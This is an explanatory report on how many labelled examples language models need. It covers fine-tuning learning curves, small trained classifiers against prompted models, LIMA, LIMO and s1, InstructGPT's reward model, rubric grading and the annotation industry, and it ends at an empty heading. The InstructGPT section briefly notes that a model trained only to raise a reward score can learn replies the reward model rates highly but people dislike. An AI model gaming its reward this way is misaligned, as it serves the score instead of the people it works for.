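In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, separately for 30 tasks, including legal, medical and banking texts, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. For each task they trained on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. These counts exclude the labelled validation examples used to decide when to stop training, which numbered at most a fifth of the training examples, so 50 training examples came with at most 10 more.

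| Labelled training examples | Median accuracy over the 30 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 49% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 200 | 78% |
| 500 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 2,500 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 94% |

Most tasks had levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples, and raising the limit to 10,000 for the 15 tasks with enough data changed little. Tasks differed widely, though, which the medians don't show. On a puzzle about what somebody could have been doing at what time, accuracy rose from 25% to 100%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first 50 examples. On a puzzle about objects that people swap with one another, it rose from 20% to 95%, but far more slowly. On some tasks, accuracy hardly changed until the training set passed a certain size, and then improved sharply. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how quickly a task would improve.

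Some of the fast gains may come from learning the answer format rather than the task. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the model scored 26% before fine-tuning, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The scoring accepts only exact matches with the expected answer, so the model was probably replying in the wrong form. Fifty examples are plenty to correct that, just as a few worked examples helped GPT-3 with the format of its answers.

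### Predicting the number in advance

Before paying for labels, a team would like to know whether its task needs only a few examples. Je and Raffel first summarized each task's learning curve as a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the highest attainable score, taken as the higher of human accuracy and the best fine-tuned result. The AUC is close to 1 if a task needs few examples and close to 0 if it needs many.

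The area depends on how the axis for the number of examples is scaled. Je and Raffel's formula averages over every number from 0 to 5,000, which suggests an ordinary scale, but their measurements use a logarithmic one. The position of n examples on the axis is

x = log n / log 5,000

The base of the logarithm cancels out. Fifty examples lie at 0.46 on the axis and 500 at 0.73, so the first 50 take up nearly half of it. If accuracy rises in a straight line to its maximum at 50 examples, the area is 0.77. The puzzle about times has this same area, the highest of the 30, and BoolQ has the lowest, 0.165.

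To predict the area, the researchers run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, pick out the 10% on which it is least confident, and have people label 32 of those. For each of the 32, they compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the parameters should change to improve the answer. They then take the median cosine similarity between the directions for every pair of examples. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. If all the examples call for similar changes to the parameters, learning from one helps with the others, and a few should be enough.

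A straight line fitted to the measured tasks converts the similarity s into a predicted area. For Llama it is

AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × s

The average similarity over the 30 tasks was 0.21, which gives an AUC of 0.424. Je and Raffel then assume that the whole learning curve has the shape

f(x) = x^p, with p = (1 − AUC) / AUC

The area under x^p between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1), and this value of p makes it equal to the AUC. Here p is 1.36. Suppose the team wants 80% of the possible improvement. Solving x^1.36 = 0.8 gives x = 0.85, and converting back from the logarithmic axis gives 5,000^0.85, or about 1,400 examples. (Reading 0.85 as a share of 5,000 would have given 4,250.)

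The predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average. In this example, an error of that size would move the answer to about 850 or 2,000, so the method gives little more than the right order of magnitude. It still saves labels. For a target of 80%, labelling all 5,000 examples at the start wasted about 3,200 labels per task on average. Adding labels in steps wasted none but took four extra rounds of fine-tuning. Starting from the predicted number wasted about 750 and took one extra round.

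Besides the 32 labels, the method needs fully labelled tasks on which to fit the line first, and Mistral 7B, another open model, needed a different line from Llama. The method also assumes that 5,000 examples bring the model close to its best performance. On two broad exam-style tests, one general and one medical, the model was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples.

### Small trained classifiers against large prompted models

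Prompting a larger model is an alternative to fine-tuning a smaller one. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) fine-tuned small BERT-type models on growing sets of labels and recorded how many labels they needed to outperform the best of several larger models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The larger models received either an instruction alone or an instruction with as many worked examples as were useful.

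| Task | Possible answers | Labels to overtake an instruction alone | Labels to overtake an instruction with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of a request (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| Positive or negative film review (SST2) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
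| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no question on a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |

The paper's main figure of 100 labels is an average over results that differ more than a hundredfold. It also describes a typical run, and results vary a lot between runs when a model is fine-tuned on few examples. Requiring the small model's bad runs to beat the other model's good runs raised the number of labels needed by 100–200% on average.

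Large models have improved since then, and 2026 brought models built for this kind of work. A typed decision model takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without any training on the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared one such model, Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September, with a fine-tuned relative of BERT. On hate speech, the trained model overtook Jev after 100–250 labels and finished well ahead, scoring 0.70 to Jev's 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a collection of user requests with 64 possible purposes, it needed 2,500–5,000 labels to overtake Jev. On another with 150 purposes, it never clearly did, even with the full training set. Both comparisons on user requests slightly favoured Jev, since it only had to choose from a shortlist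 of related purposes that always included the right one.

Hate speech is hard for a prompted model largely because annotators follow rules that the label's name doesn't convey. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the original method in 24 published papers with Jev and scored it on 46 test sets. In one test set, annotators had used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that praise hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, whereas the annotators had applied it to 150. Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan judged an unstated convention like this one to be the main cause in 18 of them. That count is approximate because an AI model drafted the judgements and one of the researchers checked them.

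Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all 8 where the published method had not learned from the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Jev did worse than the published method on all five tasks with more than 300 possible labels. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, so 12 out of 46 isn't an estimate of how often a prompt is enough in general. They could not predict from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough.

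They also measured what 500 training labels add on 13 tasks. Using the labels to rewrite the questions and correct Jev's probabilities closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published method, for under $2 a search. Fine-tuning a BERT-type model closed 59%. Fine-tuning an open model with 27 billion parameters using LoRA closed 97%. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. All three methods also used the validation labels, which brought the total to between 876 and 1,500 labels. So the most accurate option is to train the large model, which the older choice between a small trained model and a large prompted one leaves out.

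Studies in specialist fields mostly find that labels still help, though by smaller margins. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a BERT model trained on thousands of sentences from German climate news beat a large model prompted with eight examples by five points out of 100. BERT won even though it was given only one preceding sentence as context and the large model was given the whole article. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) found that prompted models usually performed slightly worse than conventional classifiers. Including one worked example in the prompt helped them a great deal, but using more than a few added little.

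Speed can matter as much as accuracy. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison on customer-service messages in which the best large models were about eight points more accurate than a small trained classifier, but the classifier was 56 times faster. Sending only the classifier's uncertain cases to a large model took half as long as using the large model alone and came within about 2% of its accuracy.

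For languages with little text online, the results conflict. In Luxembourgish, *ltzGLUE* (2026) found that fine-tuned models did better on tasks that depend on sentence structure, and that prompted models were competitive only on a few coarser tasks, such as identifying a topic. In several South Slavic languages, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that large models given only an instruction often matched or beat fine-tuned ones at classifying text by sentiment, topic and genre. The type of task may explain much of the difference, since the name of a topic or genre usually describes it well.

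Labelled examples help little when a model has seen almost none of the language in pre-training. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning brought minimal improvement in such languages, while adding word-by-word or sentence-by-sentence translations to the prompt helped significantly. For the other low-resource languages in the study, fine-tuning usually did better than prompting.

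## Can about a thousand good examples make an assistant or a reasoner?

Labelled examples for one task teach a model that task, but an assistant has to handle whatever its users type, from a tax question to a wedding speech, and no team can collect examples of everything. Developers still turn base models into assistants by fine-tuning them on examples, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether that takes a thousand examples or a million.

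A base model only continues text. If the input is "What is the capital of Peru?", the most likely continuation may be "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz questions come in lists. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of request, each paired with a good reply. The loss usually counts only the reply's tokens, and special markers show where the request ends. The tuned model answers requests, including kinds its examples did not cover.

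In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that instruction tuning only teaches it which of its many ways of continuing a text to use with a user. For example, a base model trained on enough geography already gives "Lima" a high probability after "The capital of Peru is". If the hypothesis is correct, a small set of examples should be enough for instruction tuning, provided that every example shows the wanted behaviour.

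### LIMA and AlpaGasus

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA, for "less is more for alignment". They took 750 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote most of the others themselves in a consistent, helpful tone.

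Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 new requests with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's reply as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA was weak at multi-turn conversations, which its training examples lacked. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations from 45% to 76%.

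The researchers also varied the training set, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and ChatGPT as the grader. Going from 2,000 to 32,000 Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades. The grades did improve when the researchers filtered out poor answers, and when they replaced wikiHow articles, which all answer a "how to" question, with more varied Stack Exchange examples. Because all the extra examples came from the same site, the experiment gives little evidence of what 30,000 examples of different kinds would have added.

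AlpaGasus, by Lichang Chen and colleagues in the same year, filtered an existing dataset. Stanford's assistant Alpaca had been trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, many of them wrong or pointless. Chen's team had ChatGPT grade every example from 0 to 5 and trained a model on only the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred this model to Alpaca and to a model trained on 9,000 examples picked at random. The new model did not improve at programming, which the researchers blamed on their filter because it had removed 88% of the coding examples. PiKa (October 2025) reported that training on 30,000 machine-written examples with deliberately difficult requests gave better results than training on Magpie, a machine-written set ten times larger, on two chat benchmarks scored by an AI model.

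### Judges who reward style

People and AI judges rated the replies in all of this work, and both like a fluent, well-organised reply. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley showed how misleading such ratings can be. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and crowd workers at first rated the results as comparable to ChatGPT. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but on tests with right and wrong answers they had hardly improved at anything the training examples did not cover.

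In 2024, Hao Zhao and colleagues took standard instruction datasets and kept only the 1,000 examples with the longest replies, without checking quality in any other way. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and another AI model, the resulting models beat those trained on LIMA's examples or AlpaGasus's selection. They also stayed competitive on factual tests. Some of the benefit credited to careful curation may therefore have come from longer replies.

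None of this refutes the superficial alignment hypothesis. If anything, it suggests that manner can be taught with very few examples. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues (2023) got assistant-like replies from base models without fine-tuning, by putting three well-written sample exchanges in the prompt. But a test that mostly measures manner can't show whether a thousand examples are enough to teach anything else.

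### Eight hundred solutions

Mathematics is a stricter test, because a wrong answer scores nothing however well it reads. By early 2025 the best systems for competition problems were reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working, checking and reconsidering it, before they answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LIMO* that a few hundred worked solutions are enough to teach a model to do this, if it has already learned the mathematics in pre-training and each solution shows long, careful reasoning. Developers had widely assumed that a model needs a great many.

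Their paper has two versions with different data and different scores. The first, from February 2025, used 817 examples. The July version used 800 and describes the selection in detail. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. They then gave a stronger model 32 attempts at each remaining problem and kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. Reasoning models wrote the solutions. A formula scored each solution, with 30% of the score for length and the rest for how often it used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". The 800 highest-scoring solutions became the training set.

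Both versions fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on two far larger sets. AIME 2024 is an American school competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems. The average covers ten tests, including Chinese exams and university science.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average |
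| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen2.5 as released) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| LIMO, February version | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 72.8 |
| LIMO, July version | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| NuminaMath (random part) | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |

The larger sets do badly here, and NuminaMath even made the model worse. But NuminaMath differs in more than size, because its solutions give ordinary step-by-step working without the long checking of a reasoning model. Training on brief solutions can do harm by itself, as an experiment with another set shows below.

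OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison for LIMO, since a reasoning model wrote its solutions too, but its score in the table looks low. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), who built the set, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on it that averaged 83.7 on AIME 2024, MATH500 and a third competition test. The model that Ye and colleagues trained on the same examples averages 70.4 on those tests, while LIMO averages 81.3 in the February version and 85.1 in the July one. The two teams trained and scored their models separately, which may account for the gap between 83.7 and 70.4. Going by the 83.7 average, LIMO's 800 examples roughly match the 114,000 at competition mathematics, which is still a remarkable reduction in data.

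Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported something similar with s1, which came out within days of LIMO. From 59,000 questions they chose 1,000 for difficulty and variety, had Google's Gemini write the reasoning, and fine-tuned the same Qwen model. It solved 50.0% of AIME 2024, against 36.7% after 1,000 random questions and 53.3% after all 59,000. Since each problem is worth 3.3 points, the small set fell one problem short of the full one. (The score of 56.7% that s1 is known for came from a trick at answering time. When the model tried to stop, the researchers added the word "Wait", and it went on working.)

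### What the small sets took for granted

LIMA started from a base model, but LIMO and s1 started from an Instruct model, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned on more than a million examples. LIMO's 800 solutions added long reasoning to a model that could already solve 79% of the problems in MATH500.

Ye and colleagues showed how much the results depend on pre-training. In the February version, they gave the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design whose pre-training had included less and poorer mathematics and code. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 94.8%. This supports their hypothesis, as they argued. But "less is more" describes only the last stage of training, because the 817 examples were much less useful without the additional mathematics that Alibaba had included in the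 newer model's pre-training.

Some of that mathematics may have come from the test problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (July 2025) gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of the words of MATH500 problems, and it completed more than half of the problems word for word. It completed none from a set of problems newer than the model. Ye and colleagues removed test questions from their 800 examples, but only Alibaba can remove them from Qwen's pre-training data.

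The 2025 AIME is a useful check for memorisation, because its problems appeared after Qwen2.5. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that the February model scored 44.6%. That is 12 points below its score on the 2024 exam, though models in other studies dropped too, so the 2025 exam may have been harder. The score is still far above the 16.5% the model got on the 2024 problems before fine-tuning, so memorised test questions can't explain most of LIMO's gain.

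Stronger models also wrote the solutions, a practice called distillation, so the thousand examples pass on some of the ability of a teacher that cost far more to train. Guha and colleagues measured the teacher's effect by comparing models trained on the same 1,000 questions from s1 with solutions from three different teachers. On AIME 2025, the model trained on Gemini's solutions scored 26.7%, and the one trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with openly published parameters, scored 60.0%. On AIME 2024, both scored 56.7%. The model trained on Claude 3.7's solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 87.0% on MATH500, where the DeepSeek-R1 version scored 95.4%.

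### Reinforcement learning on a handful of problems

Reinforcement learning needs only the correct final answer to each problem as a label, with no solutions from a teacher. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each attempt's final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

*LIMR* (2025), from GAIR-NLP, the lab behind LIMO, applied the small-set idea to reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics averaged 40.5 on three competition tests before reinforcement learning and 57.0 after training on 8,523 problems. It averaged 58.1 with 1,389 chosen problems and 49.4 with 1,389 random ones, so selection added almost nine points at that size. But the selection procedure first trains on all 8,523 problems and then uses the records of that run to pick the smaller set, which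 reduces total training only if developers reuse it.

In April 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues reduced the training set to one problem, which asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The reference answer was 12.8 miles an hour, although the exact value is nearer 12.7. Training on this problem raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one.

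Training on one problem still gives the model plenty of text to learn from, because it writes a fresh batch of attempts at every step and learns from all of them. Even so, a single question about sails can't teach algebra, geometry and probability, so the model must have been able to do most of this already. Rulin Shao and colleagues found further evidence of that within weeks. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model at random, and its MATH500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo, which are open models from other developers, often gained nothing from random rewards. Results of this kind therefore depend partly on Qwen, and they don't show that one problem would bring out the same ability in other model families.

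### From a thousand examples to a million

LIMO and s1 used a 32-billion-parameter model. With smaller models, more examples clearly help. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on LIMO, on s1's questions with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and on random samples from their own large pool of questions, which DeepSeek-R1 had also answered. They also tested models trained on parts of OpenThoughts3, the 2025 successor to OpenThoughts-114k. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

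| Training set | Examples | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 49.1 | 29.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.5 | 34.0 |
| s1 questions | 1,000 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Random draw | 1,000 | 57.8 | 37.1 |
| Random draw | 10,000 | 61.3 | 37.6 |
| Random draw | 100,000 | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| Random draw | 500,000 | 72.3 | 48.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 10,000 | 72.3 | 33.9 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 82.2 | 37.8 |

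A random draw of a thousand examples did about as well as the two hand-picked sets. Larger random draws kept improving results up to 500,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. The first thousand examples produced roughly two-fifths of the total gain on each test, which is why small sets look so good, but a team that stops there misses the other three-fifths.

OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million examples, and Guha and colleagues measured what they add on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

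| Test | No fine-tuning | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |

When used to train the same model, OpenThoughts3 gave better results than LIMO and the DeepSeek-R1 version of s1. It also beat other large datasets at every size tested. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples scored higher on AIME 2024 than LIMO's 32-billion-parameter model.

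For the same Qwen model trained on the same 100,000 examples, Li and colleagues report 41.8 on GPQA Diamond, while Guha and colleagues report 51.0. Li's team cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, half of Guha's limit, which may partly explain the gap. Comparisons within each table are more reliable than comparisons between the two tables.

Model size partly reconciles LIMO with these results. When Li and colleagues repeated the random draws with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised its MATH500 score from 86.3 to 88.5, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model had gained almost ten points. On GPQA Diamond, the large model still gained four points, nearly as many as the small one. No number of fine-tuning examples in this study made up for the small model's weaker starting point. With 1,000 examples, the large model beat the small model with 500,000 by at least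 14 points on all four tests.

Knowledge is where fine-tuning seems to add least. Guha and colleagues included multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many fields. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.7 before fine-tuning and 10.2 after 1.2 million examples. Zhou's hypothesis predicts something like this, because a model that never learned a fact in pre-training has nothing for long reasoning to bring out. (Chance and the format of the questions may also play a part at such low scores.)

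### What makes an example good

Quality mattered in the large sets too. AM, a public collection of 1.4 million reasoning examples, is bigger than OpenThoughts3, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 42.1 over twelve tests, compared with 55.3 for one trained on OpenThoughts3. Guha's team had earlier released a set of about a million examples. Replacing it with OpenThoughts3, which is only a fifth larger, raised the AIME 2025 score from 38.7 to 53.3.

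The improved recipe came out of more than 1,000 controlled experiments, most of which compared training sets of 31,600 examples. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, reports that the source of the questions affected scores the most. With DeepSeek-R1 answering every question, the best source of coding questions gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst gave 21.6. Combining the two best coding sources gave 41.3, while combining sixteen gave 36.4, so variety did not help by itself. This conflicts with LIMA's finding about wikiHow, though variety means something different in the two studies, and the sixteen sources included weaker ones.

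Guha's, Li's and Ye's teams all found that difficult questions were better training material. Ye's team trained on three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, and the hardest set gave a gain of about 16 points on AIME 2024. That result is weaker than it looks, because the hardest problems came from earlier years of the AIME and so were also the most similar to the test. But the same set also gave the best score on MATH500.

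Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing doubtful answers from the training examples, and surprisingly, none clearly beat keeping everything. On the older OpenThoughts-114k dataset, checking the answers raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average from 62.1 to 64.5 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.0 to 41.9. Models trained on solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B also did better than those trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on several tests, by 23 points on one of them.

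Length and self-correction mattered a great deal. The researchers took 12,000 examples and removed the second thoughts introduced by phrases such as "wait", which cut the average solution from about 11,600 tokens to about 330. A model trained on the full solutions scored 34.0 on AIME 2024, while one trained on the shortened solutions scored 5.0, worse than with no fine-tuning. Training only on solutions that were already under 2,048 tokens gave 16.7. This fits the idea that the examples mainly teach a way of working. It also means that a human editor might well have cut examples that are good for this purpose.

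Which examples are good also depends on the model. Yuto Harada and colleagues fine-tuned more than 1,000 models on a range of instruction sets in June 2025. Some pairings of training set and test worked for every base model, but the results of others varied widely between models. In many cases, the perplexity of the training text, which measures how well the base model could already predict it, was a better predictor of the results than the text's similarity to the test.

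## Has human annotation become unnecessary?

The companies that build the leading models still pay experts large and rising sums, mostly for work very different from labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They do so even though models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in most of the reasoning sets above, and a program can check the final answer to a competition problem.

### Forty contractors and a reward model

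InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT, shows what human annotation looked like at the start of this change. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 requests, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. They also ranked the quality of models' replies to about 33,000 requests.

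Ranking produces many comparisons with little effort. A ranking of K replies gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies per request, so 33,000 requests gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

To turn the rankings into a training signal, the researchers built a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number r for a reply instead of probabilities for the next token. The penalty for each pair is

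penalty = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a contractor would prefer the first reply. If the reward model gives the better reply 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, that probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the numbers are swapped, the penalty is 1.31.

At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single epoch (one pass through the data). Each reply in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times. Processing all the pairs from one request together solved the problem. A million comparisons taken from rankings contain much less information than a million separate judgements would.

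The last stage used 31,000 requests with no human labels. The fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score can produce replies that the reward model rates highly but people don't like.

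Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its input. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which cover tasks such as classification and question answering. Both versions did slightly worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 13,000 written replies alone. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, so most of the public examples were poor training for those requests.

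Pairs of contractors agreed on which reply was better 72.6% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. It therefore predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have. But it learned only the preferences of about 40 people working to OpenAI's instructions, a limit that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

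### Problems, rubrics and environments

Rankings stop being useful when the contractor can't tell which answer is right. Most people can tell which of two letters of tax advice is easier to read, but only somebody who knows tax law can tell which is correct. Developers now turn to people who know the subject, and buy tasks from them more than labels.

The simplest such task is a problem with an answer that a program can check. For example, a chemist writes a question and its solution. Current models then attempt it, because they learn nothing from a problem they always solve. A second chemist solves it without seeing the answer, and if the two answers differ, the question goes back to the writer. Humanity's Last Exam used models as a filter in this way. Of more than 70,000 attempted questions, about 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. Developers can use a finished problem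 for reinforcement learning, as Wang's team did with the problem about the wind on the sail.

Much professional work has no single final answer, so experts write a rubric to grade it, a list of things that a good answer must contain or avoid, each worth some points. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large public example. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. A model checks an answer against each criterion and adds up the points. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

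An environment adds files and software that the model has to work with. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), from a company that sells human data, has 50 such environments for tax work, with 1,789 files in total. In one case, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. United States tax law exempts up to $250,000 of the gain if the seller has lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. If Anna lived there from October 2021 until she moved out, she has 34 months of residence in the five years before an October sale and 31 months in the five years before a January sale. Both dates meet the two-year requirement, and the AI agent that took the case said either was fine.

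But the agent left out a deadline. From about the end of August 2027, Anna will have less than 24 months in the five-year period, so a long delay to the sale could cost her the exemption. She had not asked about this, and a good accountant would have told her anyway. A rubric for the case might look like this (the points are invented):

| Criterion | Points | The agent's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
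| Says that both dates qualify for the exemption | 4 | 4 |
| Warns that the exemption runs out around the end of August 2027 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrongly says that one of the two dates loses the exemption | −6 | 0 |

The agent gets 4 out of 9 points, or 44%. In training, that score would be the reward. The program would then restore the files and let the model try again.

A labelled film review gives the model one answer, "positive" or "negative", about one text. An expert needs hours, not seconds, to prepare Anna's case, but the rubric can be used to grade any answer from any model, so the expert's work can produce thousands of scores. But a mistake in the rubric also affects thousands of scores. If the expert had not thought of the August 2027 deadline, the model would not have lost marks for leaving it out.

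### What developers spend on people

Most figures about the annotation business come from the companies that sell the data, and their revenue usually includes what they pay the workers. SiliconANGLE (2025) made this point about Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor's annualised revenue, normally one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September.

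The best evidence on Mercor is a financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site, and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025. Developers of large AI models provided 91% of it, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors. By June the company had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue, a figure that Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, attributes to Mercor itself. That figure reflects only the latest rate of about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million over the half-year.

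Other sellers are of similar size. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) estimates that Handshake, a former graduate job site, has annualised revenue of $1.1 billion and keeps about $450 million of it after paying contractors. The Information puts Handshake's revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Sacra also estimates revenue of $1.5 billion for Scale AI, $1.2 billion for Surge AI and $1 billion for Mercor. Its estimates for the four companies total $4.8 billion a year, though they date from different months.

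Another estimate is that each major laboratory spends about $1 billion a year. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruitment company's guide, traces this estimate through *TIME* to micro1, another seller. It is at least compatible with Sacra's estimates, since five laboratories spending that much would account for about $5 billion. The six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a *Forbes* report relayed by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

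Pay for annotation varies widely. *TIME* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Mercor said in 2025 that its experts earned over $85 an hour on average.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), written by Mercor's chief executive in November 2026, describes more than five million experts in the company's network getting paid to train AI. They can't all have regular work. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or roughly $80 each over six months. At $85 an hour, $410 million would pay for 4.8 million hours, the work of about 4,800 people employed full-time over the same six months.

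The older business of collecting simple labels in bulk has done less well. Appen, an Australian company that grew by using crowd workers, reported that its revenue fell from $447 million in 2021 to $273 million in 2023, and Google ended its contract with the company in early 2024. Innodata, an American company that moved into data for large models, reported that its revenue grew 96% in 2024, to $170.5 million. These figures come from published accounts, so they are more trustworthy than the annualised figures from private sellers. However, both companies are small next to Scale or Mercor.

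### Models as annotators

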